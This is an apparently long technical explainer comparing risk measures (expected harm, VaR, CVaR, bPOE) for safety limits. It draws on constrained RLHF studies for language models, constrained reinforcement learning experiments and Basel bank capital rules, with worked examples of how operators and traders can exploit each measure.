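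This answers the objection, but the planner can no longer add harms across hazards. Two accidents with 20 injuries each count as 800 if the scale applies to each accident separately, but as 1,600 if it applies to the total of 40 injuries. The planner therefore has to know how often accidents coincide, which is unnecessary when severity is proportional to the number of injuries.

A convex scale can also lead to more injuries on average. If injuries are squared, 20 certain injuries count as 400, while a 2% chance of 200 injuries counts as 800. Someone who uses this scale would therefore accept five times as many expected injuries (20 instead of 4) to avoid a possible disaster. Some residents may want that, but they should know about the extra expected injuries.

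### Average-cost limits in language-model training

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. They used the harmfulness comparisons to train a cost model, which scores unsafe responses above 0. The language model then learns to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit, typically 0.

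Many researchers limit the average cost of responses, although requiring every response to be safe would be more natural. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that they do this because it is hard, with neural networks, to keep the cost of every possible response below 0. Limiting expected cost is still common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this limit part of "the standard constrained RLHF objective".

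Unlike a number of injuries, the cost that these methods average can be negative, so an especially safe response can make up for an unsafe one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, even though the second answer is unsafe.

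Their own method, RePO, replaces every negative cost with 0. The average in the example then rises to 2.5, which exceeds the limit. The average can be 0 only if every response is safe, so RePO aims to enforce a strict limit on each response while still using an expected value. In practice, it uses a penalty that grows during training up to a maximum, which doesn't guarantee that every response will be safe.

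Peng and colleagues tested the methods on two small language models. The cost model used in training also judged the responses to held-out prompts, and GPT-4o judged a second set, made up mostly of prompts from other datasets:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
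| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |

With Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B easily met the limit of 0, but even the cost model classified 23% of its responses as unsafe. RePO did better on every safety measure, but GPT-4o still classified more than a quarter of the resulting model's responses as unsafe. Part of the problem may therefore lie in the cost model, which changing the limit would not fix.

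### Stricter limits since Safe RLHF

A developer can only estimate the average cost from a sample, so a model may appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* by keeping some of the data for a final safety test. The test calculates an upper bound on the average cost that should hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

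That probability refers to whether the average is within the limit and doesn't measure how many responses are safe. Suppose a model's costs follow a normal distribution with an average of −7 and a standard deviation of 15. A test on 1,000 responses would typically give a 95% upper bound of about −6.2, so the model would comfortably pass a limit of 0, even though about 32% of its responses would have a cost above 0. More test data would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not make the responses safer.

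*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Its method, RAD, is meant to make high costs less likely than they were under the model before safety training. RAD compares the two models' costs at each percentile and rewards the new model wherever its cost is lower. Developers can give some percentiles more weight than others. Putting all the weight on the worst cases targets CVaR, while equal weights target something close to the average. The guarantee of lower risk holds only if costs don't rise at other percentiles, which the training objective encourages but doesn't strictly enforce.

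The researchers used RAD to train Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, three times each. According to the cost model, 55% of responses were safe before safety training and 93% were safe after Safe RLHF. The CVaR weighting reached 97%, and four others reached between 94% and 96%. The remaining two did worse than Safe RLHF, with 92% for equal weights and 88% for a weighting that focused on a single percentile.

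The models trained with the CVaR weighting had a higher average cost than those trained with Safe RLHF, even though fewer of their responses were unsafe. A developer who compared only the average costs would have chosen the models with more unsafe responses. The CVaR weighting also reduced helpfulness, since the reward model more often gave higher scores to the responses from Safe RLHF.

The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR-weighted model's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Two weightings that cover the whole distribution but give more weight to worse cases had a clearer advantage. Responses from one were judged less harmful in 30.4% of comparisons and more harmful in 20.7%, and those from the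 other in 28.0% and 19.9%.

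## Conditional value-at-risk and related tail measures

CVaR at confidence level α is the average harm in the worst 1 − α fraction of cases. For example, CVaR95 sets α to 0.95 and averages the harm over the worst 5% of cases. CVaR is also called superquantile or expected shortfall, and bank regulators use the latter term.

### Filling the worst 5%

If harm varies continuously, exactly 5% of the probability lies above VaR95, and CVaR95 is the expected harm given that harm exceeds VaR95. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) work out CVaR for many standard distributions in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*. For an exponential distribution, CVaR equals VaR plus the mean at every confidence level. If the mean is 10 injuries, VaR95 is about 30 and CVaR95 about 40.

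Harm that comes in a few fixed sizes needs more care. VaR95 under D is 20 injuries. Harm exceeds 20 in 2% of cases and is at least 20 in 12% of them, so neither group is the worst 5%. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain that the general definition splits the outcome at the boundary and counts only as much of it as the tail has room for:

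CVaR_α(L) = λ × VaR_α(L) + (1 − λ) × E[L | L > VaR_α(L)]

λ = (Pr(L ≤ VaR_α(L)) − α) / (1 − α)

Here λ is the part of the tail that outcomes at the VaR level fill. Under D it is (0.98 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.6, so CVaR95 is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 200 = 92. If no outcome is worse than VaR, as under A, CVaR equals VaR. The table shows what fills the five percentage points of the tail under each policy:

| Policy | 200 injuries | 20 injuries | No injuries | CVaR95 |
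|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 points | 3 points | 0 points | (400 + 60)/5 = 92 |
| A | 0 points | 5 points | 0 points | 100/5 = 20 |
| B | 2 points | 0 points | 3 points | 400/5 = 80 |

A common shortcut is to average all outcomes at or above VaR. For B, whose VaR95 is 0, this includes every case and gives a CVaR of 4 injuries instead of 80. B would then look safer than A, so an agreement that mentions CVaR should say how to calculate it.

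CVaR95 ranks the policies in the same order as expected harm, but B has four times A's CVaR95 and only twice its expected harm. A limit of 50 on CVaR95 permits only A, while a limit of 80 also permits B. With a penalty of c for each unit of CVaR95, A scores 1 − 20c and B scores 3 − 80c, so A scores higher when c exceeds 1/30.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Finding the worst 5% is awkward while a developer is still changing the policy, because the tail changes too. In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev published a formula that doesn't require anyone to identify the tail first:

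CVaR_α(L) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The term max(L − t, 0) is the excess of harm over t, or zero if there is no excess. For CVaR95, four steps show why the formula works:

1. Whatever t is, harm is at most t plus its excess over t.
2. Averaging both sides over the worst 5% of cases shows that CVaR95 is at most t plus the average excess in those cases.
3. The excess is never negative, so its average in the worst 5% is at most E[max(L − t, 0)]/0.05. The expression in the formula is therefore at least CVaR95 for every t.
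4. Now let t be VaR95. In the worst 5% of cases, harm is never below t, so it equals t plus the excess. In all other cases, harm is never above t, so the excess is zero. Both inequalities become equalities, and the expression equals CVaR95.

The slope of the expression also shows why VaR is the best t. Raising t by one injury adds 1 to the first term and subtracts about Pr(L > t)/0.05 from the second. This lowers the expression as long as the probability that harm exceeds t is above 5%, which stops being true at VaR95. Under D, the expression is 120 at t = 0, falls to 20 + (0.02 × 180)/0.05 = 92 at t = 20, and rises to 140 at t = 100.

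Replacing the excess with another function of L − t gives other measures. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of measures found by minimising t + E[g(L − t)] over t, where g determines how much outcomes above or below t count. These measures are called optimized certainty equivalents. CVaR is the case where g(u) = max(u, 0)/(1 − α), and g(u) = u gives expected harm. Averaging these two functions gives the average of the two measures, which is 11 for A, 42 for B and 49 for D. Residents who care most about disasters but don't want to ignore everything outside the tail could use this average.

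### Coherence

In 1999, Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed axioms for measures of financial risk and called a measure coherent if it satisfies them all. Written for harms L and M and a measure ρ, they are:

1. Monotonicity: if L is at most M whatever happens, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M).
2. Translation invariance: adding k certain injuries adds k to the measure, so ρ(L + k) = ρ(L) + k.
3. Positive homogeneity: multiplying every harm by a positive number k multiplies the measure by k, so ρ(kL) = kρ(L).
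4. Subadditivity: the measure of a total is at most the sum of the separate measures, so ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M).

Expected harm, the worst case and CVaR are coherent. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not, because it can violate monotonicity. With a multiple of two, a harm that is 0 or 1 with equal probability scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while a harm that is certain to be 1 scores 1, even though the first harm is never larger than the second.

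VaR is not subadditive. Suppose an operator runs two independent sites, each with a 4% chance of a loss of 100. Exactly one site suffers a loss with probability 7.68%, and both do with probability 0.16%.

| Measure | Each site | Sum of the two figures | Both sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR95 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR95 | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

For a single site, a loss of 100 fills four of the five percentage points in the tail, so CVaR95 is 80. For both sites together, a loss of 200 fills 0.16 points and a loss of 100 fills the other 4.84, so CVaR95 is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5 = 103.2. An operator could meet a VaR95 limit of 0 by reporting on each site separately, even though the two sites together exceed it.

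CVaR can't fail in this way, because each site's average loss over the worst 5% of cases for the total can't be higher than its average loss over its own worst 5%. So if two teams each keep their site's CVaR95 to at most 50, the CVaR95 of the combined loss is at most 100, however their accidents are related.

The axioms include assumptions about severity. Residents who think that an accident with 200 injuries is more than ten times as bad as one with 20 would reject positive homogeneity for injuries, but they can still use CVaR by applying it to a convex severity score. Subadditivity also assumes that harms add up. If two accidents at once would overwhelm the local hospital, the total harm is more than L + M, and the sum of the two separate limits is not a reliable limit on it.

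### Turning CVaR back into a probability

A limit on CVaR is a number of injuries, but many safety targets are probabilities. The buffered probability of exceedance (bPOE) is the inverse of CVaR and gives a probability. For a chosen level of harm x, it is the share of all cases, counted from the worst, whose harm averages x. According to *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018), bPOE was proposed because CVaR improves on quantiles such as VaR, so its inverse might also improve on the ordinary probability of exceeding x.

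The idea came from structural engineering. Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, objected that the usual probability of failure treats a slight overload and a catastrophic one alike. They compared two designs for a structure that must carry a load of 100. Both have an average strength of 150 and a 0.0429% probability of failure. One design has normally distributed strength and a 0.0263% probability of falling short of the load by more than 2, while the other can never fall short by more than 1.6.

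The formula for bPOE follows from the one for CVaR. CVaR is at most x if some t below x satisfies t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − α) ≤ x. Rearranging the inequality to isolate the tail share 1 − α gives

bPOE at x = the minimum over t < x of E[max(L − t, 0)] / (x − t)

which applies when x lies above the expected harm and no higher than the worst case.

| Policy | Probability of at least 10 injuries | bPOE at 10 | Probability of at least 100 injuries | bPOE at 100 |
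|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12% | 60% | 2% | 4.5% |
| A | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 2% | 40% | 2% | 4% |

For example, the worst 20% of cases under A average 10 injuries, because they consist of the 10% with 20 injuries and another 10% with none. By ordinary probability, B is better at a threshold of 10 and A is better at a threshold of 100, but by bPOE, A is better at both. A has a lower bPOE than B at every threshold above 2 injuries and up to 200, so residents could rank the two policies without agreeing on a threshold.

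A limit on bPOE is equivalent to a limit on CVaR. For example, requiring a bPOE of at most 5% at 100 injuries is the same as requiring a CVaR95 of at most 100. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) calls the two inverse measures, since fixing one determines the other. This relationship is slightly more complicated when harm can take only a few fixed sizes, because several tail shares can have the same average. Under A, the worst 1% and the worst 10% both average 20 injuries. bPOE has two versions for such cases, and the formula above gives the larger share.

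bPOE is more useful as a score to minimise or compare. Residents may find it easier to name a level of harm they fear than a confidence level. A score between 0 and 1 also fits the scale Dalrymple and colleagues use for safety specifications. Norton and colleagues found another advantage in choosing investments. For a fixed threshold, the same portfolio had the lowest bPOE under every distribution in a class that included the normal and the heavier-tailed Student-t, whereas the portfolio with the lowest CVaR at a fixed confidence level depended on which distribution they assumed.

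However, bPOE is easy to misread as an ordinary probability. D has a bPOE of 60% at 10 injuries, but it injures anyone at all in only 12% of cases. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) describes the buffered probability as more conservative than the ordinary one. For exponentially distributed harm, it is always about 2.7 times as high. Replacing the ordinary probability with the buffered one while keeping the same tolerance therefore makes the requirement stricter.

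### Who chooses the confidence level?

The mathematics does not determine α. Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes is a convention, and averaging the worst 1% or 30% would be just as valid. Critics can fairly say that choosing α is a value judgement, even though it looks like a technical setting.

The choice of tail share doesn't always affect the ranking. A has a lower CVaR than B at every tail share, averaging 20 injuries against 200 in the worst 2% of cases, 20 against 40 in the worst 10%, and 2 against 4 over all cases. If A's accident had a probability of 30% instead of 10%, A would still be better in the worst 5% of cases, averaging 20 injuries against 80, but B would be better in the worst half, averaging 8 against A's 12. The ranking would change at a tail share of 20%, where both average 20 injuries.

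Developers also choose α for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues averaged the worst 30% to control risk strongly enough while keeping the problem solvable. Very small shares also leave little data to average. In 1,000 trial runs, the worst 5% contains 50 runs, but the worst 0.1% contains only one. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can perform worse than VaR on new data if the model of the tail is poor. They suggest mixed CVaR, a weighted average of CVaR at several levels, as an alternative.

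A defender of CVaR can reply that the other measures need similar judgements. A chance constraint requires both a threshold and a tolerance. Expected harm is the same as CVaR with α = 0, and giving disasters no extra weight is also a judgement. Parties can also calculate CVaR at many levels before they negotiate, and they need to argue about α only if the ranking changes within the range they consider reasonable. Mixed CVaR still involves a value judgement, since someone has to choose the weights. The objection is therefore a weak reason to prefer another measure, though it does give parties a good reason to negotiate α openly.

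### Plans that partial news can overturn

A second objection concerns decisions over time. A plan that has the lowest CVaR today may no longer have it once some news arrives, even if the news is exactly what the planner allowed for. Suppose a plant runs overnight and an alarm may ring:

- No alarm (95%): nobody is injured.
- Alarm (5%): the operator has two options.
  - Repair the fault while the plant is running: 200 injuries with probability 5%, otherwise none.
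  - Evacuate in a hurry: 20 injuries for certain.

| Plan if the alarm rings | CVaR95 in the evening | CVaR95 after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 10 | 200 |
| Evacuate | 20 | 20 |

In the evening, the worst 5% of cases are the nights with an alarm. Repairing leads to an average of 10 injuries on those nights and evacuating leads to 20, so repairing has the lower CVaR95. After the alarm, the worst 5% of the remaining cases are the ones where the repair goes wrong and injures 200 people, so evacuating now has the lower CVaR95. If the residents had agreed to the repair plan because of its lower CVaR95, they would want to abandon it once the alarm sounded, even though their values hadn't changed and they had learned nothing surprising.

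Expected harm can't cause such a reversal, because the expected value in the evening is the average of the expected values after each kind of news. Both before and after the alarm, repairing has half the expected harm of evacuating.

One response is to keep to the original plan, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows how to do this consistently. In the evening, the best t for the repair plan is 0. If the operator keeps t at 0 after the alarm instead of recalculating the VaR, the remaining task is to minimise an expected excess, and repairing is still the better option. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar method in its learning algorithms, adding the running total of the cost to the information on which the system bases its actions, so that those actions can depend on how much of the allowance is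 left. Keeping t fixed makes the plan consistent, but after an alarm people must accept a 5% risk of 200 injuries because of a calculation from the previous evening.

Another response is to use a nested measure, which starts at the last decision and works backwards, applying CVaR at each stage and treating the result as the harm of reaching that stage. In the example, repairing has a value of 200 after the alarm. A 5% chance of reaching a stage with that value has a CVaR95 of 200, so the nested value in the evening is also 200. Evacuating has a value of 20 at both times, so the operator never has a reason to change the plan.

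Nested measures also have drawbacks. The value of 200 for repairing comes from the worst 5% of the worst 5%, which is a 0.25% tail, and the tail shrinks further with more stages. The result is no longer the average harm in any fixed share of nights, so it is harder to explain to residents. Evacuating also doubles expected injuries, from 0.5 to 1 per night.

### Learning under a CVaR limit

Chow and colleagues developed algorithms that learn a policy while keeping CVaR or the probability of a high cost within a limit. The algorithms adjust the threshold t, the policy and a multiplier together. The threshold moves towards the VaR of the current policy. The policy changes to reduce its ordinary cost plus the multiplier times the constraint term. The multiplier adjusts in the same way as the penalty coefficient in algorithms for expected harm. The researchers proved that the algorithms converge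 to a policy that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall.

In one of their tests, a buyer had up to 20 periods in which to purchase an item. The price doubled with a probability of 65% in each period and otherwise halved, and waiting had a small cost. The limit was a CVaR95 of 3 or, as a chance constraint, a 5% probability of a total cost of at least 3. The researchers used policy-gradient methods, which learn from complete runs, and actor-critic methods, which also train a model to predict future costs. They then simulated 10,000 runs with each finished policy:

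| Training | Limit | Average cost | VaR95 | CVaR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | Chance constraint | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR95 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | Chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR95 | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |

With actor-critic training, the chance constraint kept VaR95 well below 3, but the average of the worst 5% was higher than with no limit. The CVaR limit reduced that average by a third. With policy-gradient training, the two limits gave almost the same result, so the difference between them depends partly on the algorithm. The policies with CVaR limits were also more cautious than necessary. Policy-gradient training ended with a CVaR95 of 2 when 3 was allowed, and its average cost was 70% higher than without a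 limit. Chow and colleagues attribute the excess caution to the algorithms settling on a local optimum.

A second test simulated advertising on a large company's website, where the aim was to get clicks. The limit required an average of at least 0.12 clicks in the worst 5% of cases. Policy-gradient training raised this average from 0.037 to 0.126, but the overall average fell from 0.396 to 0.287.

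Chow and colleagues use CVaR to limit the total harm in the worst runs. Lee and colleagues instead pool the individual moments of all runs and limit the average harm over the worst moments. A run with many slight harms might have a high total even if no single moment is bad, so residents should know which version an agreement uses.

In four simulated navigation tasks, a simple robot incurred a cost of 1 at every step on which it broke a safety rule. The researchers added random noise to its actions and compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without any limit:

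| Task | Cost, no limit | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, no limit | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0.0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0.0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0.0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0.0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The violations disappeared in the final ten evaluation runs, although the robot lost almost 90% of its reward in the Button task. These results reveal little about CVaR in particular, because the limit was zero. A cost that can't be negative has a CVaR of zero only if its expected value is zero, so a limit on expected cost would have set the same requirement. Further experiments, which limited the speed of simulated robots, are more informative. In them, t settled at the speed that the robot exceeded 30% of the time, which is the best t according to the formula.

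*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared limits on expected cost with limits on CVaR. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10-metre square arena with eight obstacles, and each step within half a metre of an obstacle had a cost of 1. The researchers built seven methods on related learning algorithms, trained each one five times and tested it on ten routes. Their own method, VIA, limited the CVaR, here the average total cost of the worst 10% of runs, to 10.

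| Method | Limit on | Reached the goal | Collided | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | Not reported |
| TD7 | Nothing | 78.0% | 12.0% | Not reported |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Expected cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO | Expected cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

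VIA did best, but RCPO, which limits only the expected cost, did better than the other two CVaR methods. The ranking therefore can't be due to the choice of measure alone. The results also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 4.9 percentage points for VIA's success rate and 8.9 for RCPO's.

He and colleagues also varied the tail share within VIA. The robot collided in 12% of runs when the measure averaged the worst 90% of cases, 10% when it averaged the worst half, and 1.7% when it averaged the worst 10%. This is a better test of the measure because the algorithm stays the same. However, averaging over a smaller tail gives a value at least as high as averaging over a larger one, so if the limit stayed at 10, the requirement became stricter as the tail shrank. A lower limit on expected cost might have had a similar effect.

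After training, He et al. checked how each policy responded to slightly wrong sensor readings. They calculated bounds on the robot's possible actions and simulated a sample of those actions to look for collisions. VIA passed in 99.1% of the states they examined and RCPO in 97.4%, even though RCPO had the lower average cost. They note that this check does not formally prove that the robot is safe in operation. In 500 trials with a physical robot, VIA passed the same check in 99.2% of states, but the robot collided in 8% of trials, compared with 1.7% in simulation.

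## How each measure treats severity beyond the threshold

Suppose a new study finds that the large accident would injure 2,000 people instead of 200, still with a probability of 2%. The measures for policy B respond differently:

| Measure for B | 200 injuries | 2,000 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 10 injuries | 2% | 2% |
| VaR95 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected harm | 4 | 40 |
| CVaR95 | 80 | 800 |

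B still meets a 5% limit on the probability of at least 10 injuries, so the operator would still choose it. But it no longer meets a limit of 5 on expected harm or a limit of 80 on CVaR95. With a penalty on expected harm, the operator now switches from B to A at a coefficient of about 0.05 per injury, down from 1.

A chance constraint reflects the change only if its threshold is above 200 and no higher than 2,000. With τ at 1,000, for example, the probability under B rises from 0% to 2%. Whoever sets a single threshold has to guess how large the accidents could be.

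### A small harm that is certain

A new policy, C, injures exactly five people every time it runs. B's accident again injures 200.

| Policy | Probability of at least 5 injuries | Probability of at least 10 injuries | Expected harm | CVaR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 2 | 20 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 4 | 80 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 5 | 5 |

B has slightly lower expected harm than C but a much higher CVaR95. Under a chance constraint, C is the worst policy if τ is 5 and the best if τ is 6. The choice of a 5% tail matters much less here than the choice of τ, because C has a lower CVaR than B for every tail share below 80%.

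Adding up harm over many runs can reverse the CVaR95 ranking. Over 10,000 runs, C injures 50,000 people. If the runs are independent, B causes about 200 accidents, and the worst 5% of outcomes average about 229 accidents, or 45,800 injuries. B therefore has the lower CVaR95 for the total. But if one shared fault made all the runs fail together, B would have a 2% chance of injuring two million people, and C would again have a far lower CVaR95. Copies of one AI model could well share a fault, so it matters to residents whether a limit applies to each run or to the whole deployment.

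### What an optimiser does with indifference

An optimiser that maximises benefit within a limit has no reason to avoid harm that leaves the measure unchanged. Suppose a containment wall keeps B's accident at 200 injuries instead of 2,000 but reduces the operator's benefit by 0.5 units. Under a limit on the probability of at least 10 injuries, the operator gains by leaving out the wall. With a penalty of 0.1 units per expected injury, the operator would keep the wall, because leaving it out would add 0.5 units of benefit but increase the penalty by 3.6.

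The other measures have indifferences of their own:

| Change | Probability of at least 10 injuries | Expected harm | CVaR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's accident becomes ten times larger | 2% → 2% | 4 → 40 | 80 → 800 |
| B's accident becomes ten times larger and ten times rarer | 2% → 0.2% | 4 → 4 | 80 → 80 |
| A's accident happens every time | 10% → 100% | 2 → 20 | 20 → 20 |

Expected harm and CVaR95 both allow an operator to exchange an accident for one that is larger and proportionally rarer. For example, neither measure changes if a 2% chance of 200 injuries becomes a 0.2% chance of 2,000. CVaR is linear in severity within the tail, which may surprise residents who chose it because they fear disasters. With a smaller tail, the measure would increase, since the average over the worst 1% of outcomes rises from 200 to 400 injuries. Expected harm would increase if severity were measured on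 a convex scale. If severity is the square of the number of injuries, for instance, expected severity rises from 800 to 8,000.

In the last row, CVaR95 is already at its maximum for accidents of this size, so it would not rise if they became more frequent. Expected harm would rise, so adding a limit on it would restrict how frequent these accidents could be.

### Investors under a value-at-risk limit

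Basak and Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) works out how an investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth responds to a VaR limit, which requires that wealth fall below a floor with probability at most α. The investor can insure against any state of the market, but insurance costs most, per unit of probability, for the states in which the economy does worst.

The best plan treats three groups of states differently:

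1. In good states, the investor stays above the floor without insurance.
2. In moderately bad states, the investor buys just enough insurance to stay at the floor.
3. In the worst states, which together have a probability of exactly α, the investor buys no insurance. The limit allows some failures, and they save the most money where insurance is most expensive.

Insuring against the moderately bad states costs money, which leaves less wealth in all the others, so a large loss is larger when it occurs than it would have been without the limit. An operator in the running example could similarly meet a limit on probability by preventing the small accident, and cover the expense by leaving out the containment wall.

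Basak and Shapiro proposed a limit on expected loss instead, which caps the total value of shortfalls below the floor, weighted by the market price of insuring against them. A limit on plain expected harm has neither the floor nor the price weighting. An investor under Basak and Shapiro's limit partly insures against the worst states and loses less in them than an investor with no limit.

Across many combinations of risk aversion, time horizon and strictness, calculated losses in the worst states were 1% to 10% higher under the VaR limit than with no limit. Compared with losses under the expected-loss limit, they ranged from 1% higher to 16 times as high. The VaR limit therefore raised losses only modestly, and the larger gaps arose mostly because the expected-loss limit reduced losses. The gap also depends on how strict the expected-loss limit is. In one case, losses under the VaR limit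 were 3.4 times those under the expected-loss limit when expected loss was capped at 0.5% of initial wealth, but 1.3 times when the cap was 2%.

The result also depends on how prices move. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps to the model, the investor insured more fully, which eased the problem.

### Why bank regulators replaced value-at-risk

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, used VaR at the 99% level to calculate how much capital banks needed against trading losses. Losses in the 2007–09 financial crisis showed that this capital was insufficient. According to the Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), VaR did not account for losses with a probability below 1%. This gave banks an incentive to hold positions that carried little risk in normal conditions but could lose a great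 deal in rare ones.

In January 2016, the Basel Committee (2016) announced a shift from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, to capture "tail risk". Despite the lower level, the two are roughly equivalent if losses are normally distributed, with VaR99 at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and CVaR97.5 at 2.34.

The two measures differ when the tail is heavier. A 0.5% chance of losing 2,000, with no loss otherwise, has a VaR99 of 0 and a CVaR97.5 of 400. Under CVaR, a bank can no longer keep such a loss out of its risk figure by holding the probability below 1%.

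The Basel Committee also requires banks to calculate expected shortfall for a period of severe market stress and gives them only partial credit for diversification. Banks average two figures, one that recognises diversification across all types of risk and one that adds up the shortfall for each type separately. Earlier rules had relied on correlations from calm periods, but the benefits of diversification disappeared in the crisis. CVaR reflects how losses combine only as well as the underlying model does.

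### Traders whose own losses are capped

Changing the risk measure doesn't restrain everyone. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) studies traders to whom an extreme loss matters little more than a large one. This attitude can be rational, because a trader can lose a job and a reputation while the bank bears the rest of the loss.

Suppose a limit requires that the average loss in the worst 5% of cases be at most 100. The trader takes a position that gains 1,000 almost always and otherwise makes an enormous loss. If the loss has a probability of 1%, it can be as large as 4,500, because the other four percentage points of the tail contain gains of 1,000 and the average is (4,500 − 4 × 1,000)/5 = 100. Rarer losses can be even larger. The last column assumes that the trader's displeasure is the square root of the loss:

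| Probability of the loss | Largest loss within the limit | Trader's expected displeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,500 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 54,000 | 0.23 |
| 0.01% | 549,000 | 0.07 |

As the loss becomes rarer and larger, the trader gets closer to a guaranteed gain of 1,000 and always meets the limit. The trader makes this money by selling promises to pay out in the worst states of the market, which buyers pay a high price for. In the Black–Scholes model, a standard model for pricing options, neither an expected-shortfall limit nor a VaR limit lowers the maximum utility, and the trader can get as close to it as desired.

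*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2019) traced the failure to positive homogeneity, the axiom that multiplying a loss multiplies its measured risk by the same factor. If a position costs nothing and has a measured risk of zero, so does a position a million times as large, and the limit never stops the trader from enlarging it. The same argument applies to every coherent measure, including the plain average, if gains can offset losses.

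Whether such positions exist depends on the market. If returns are normally distributed and the limit covers the worst 1% of cases, they require an expected return above the risk-free rate of about 2.7 times its standard deviation, which is unrealistic over a year or less. For options on the S&P 500 share index, the result depended heavily on the probability model. The limit was ineffective under some plausible models with heavy tails, including one fitted to historical data.

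The researchers found that a limit works better if it applies to the expected value of a score that grows faster than the loss, such as the square of the loss. In markets with a finite number of assets, this limit fails only if someone can make money with no risk. The result supports using a convex severity scale where operators can shift risk into the tail. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) emphasises, however, that the negative results concern static limits on a portfolio's final value, and that the situation is very different when limits are dynamic.

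Unlike trading losses, injuries can't be negative, so safe runs can't offset an accident. A CVaR95 limit of 100 means that the worst 5% of cases can add at most 5 injuries to expected harm. The operator could use this allowance for a 2.5% chance of 200 injuries or a 0.025% chance of 20,000. If the operator must compensate at most 200 injuries, its expected payments are a hundred times lower for the larger accident. Capped liability therefore gives an operator a reason to prefer rare disasters. It also weakens a penalty on expected harm, because the operator never pays the full penalty after a disaster.

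### When average harm is infinite

Measures that count the full size of an accident run into trouble when its size has no clear upper limit. Suppose the probability that harm exceeds x injuries is 1/x for every x of at least 1. The probability of more than 100 injuries is 1%, so VaR99 is 100. Expected harm is the area under the curve of these probabilities:

E[L] = ∫₀^∞ Pr(L > x) dx = 1 + ∫₁^∞ (1/x) dx = ∞

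Each tenfold range of severity, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, adds the same 2.3 injuries to expected harm. There are infinitely many such ranges, so expected harm is infinite. CVaR is also infinite at every confidence level, because the tail it averages includes all the largest accidents.

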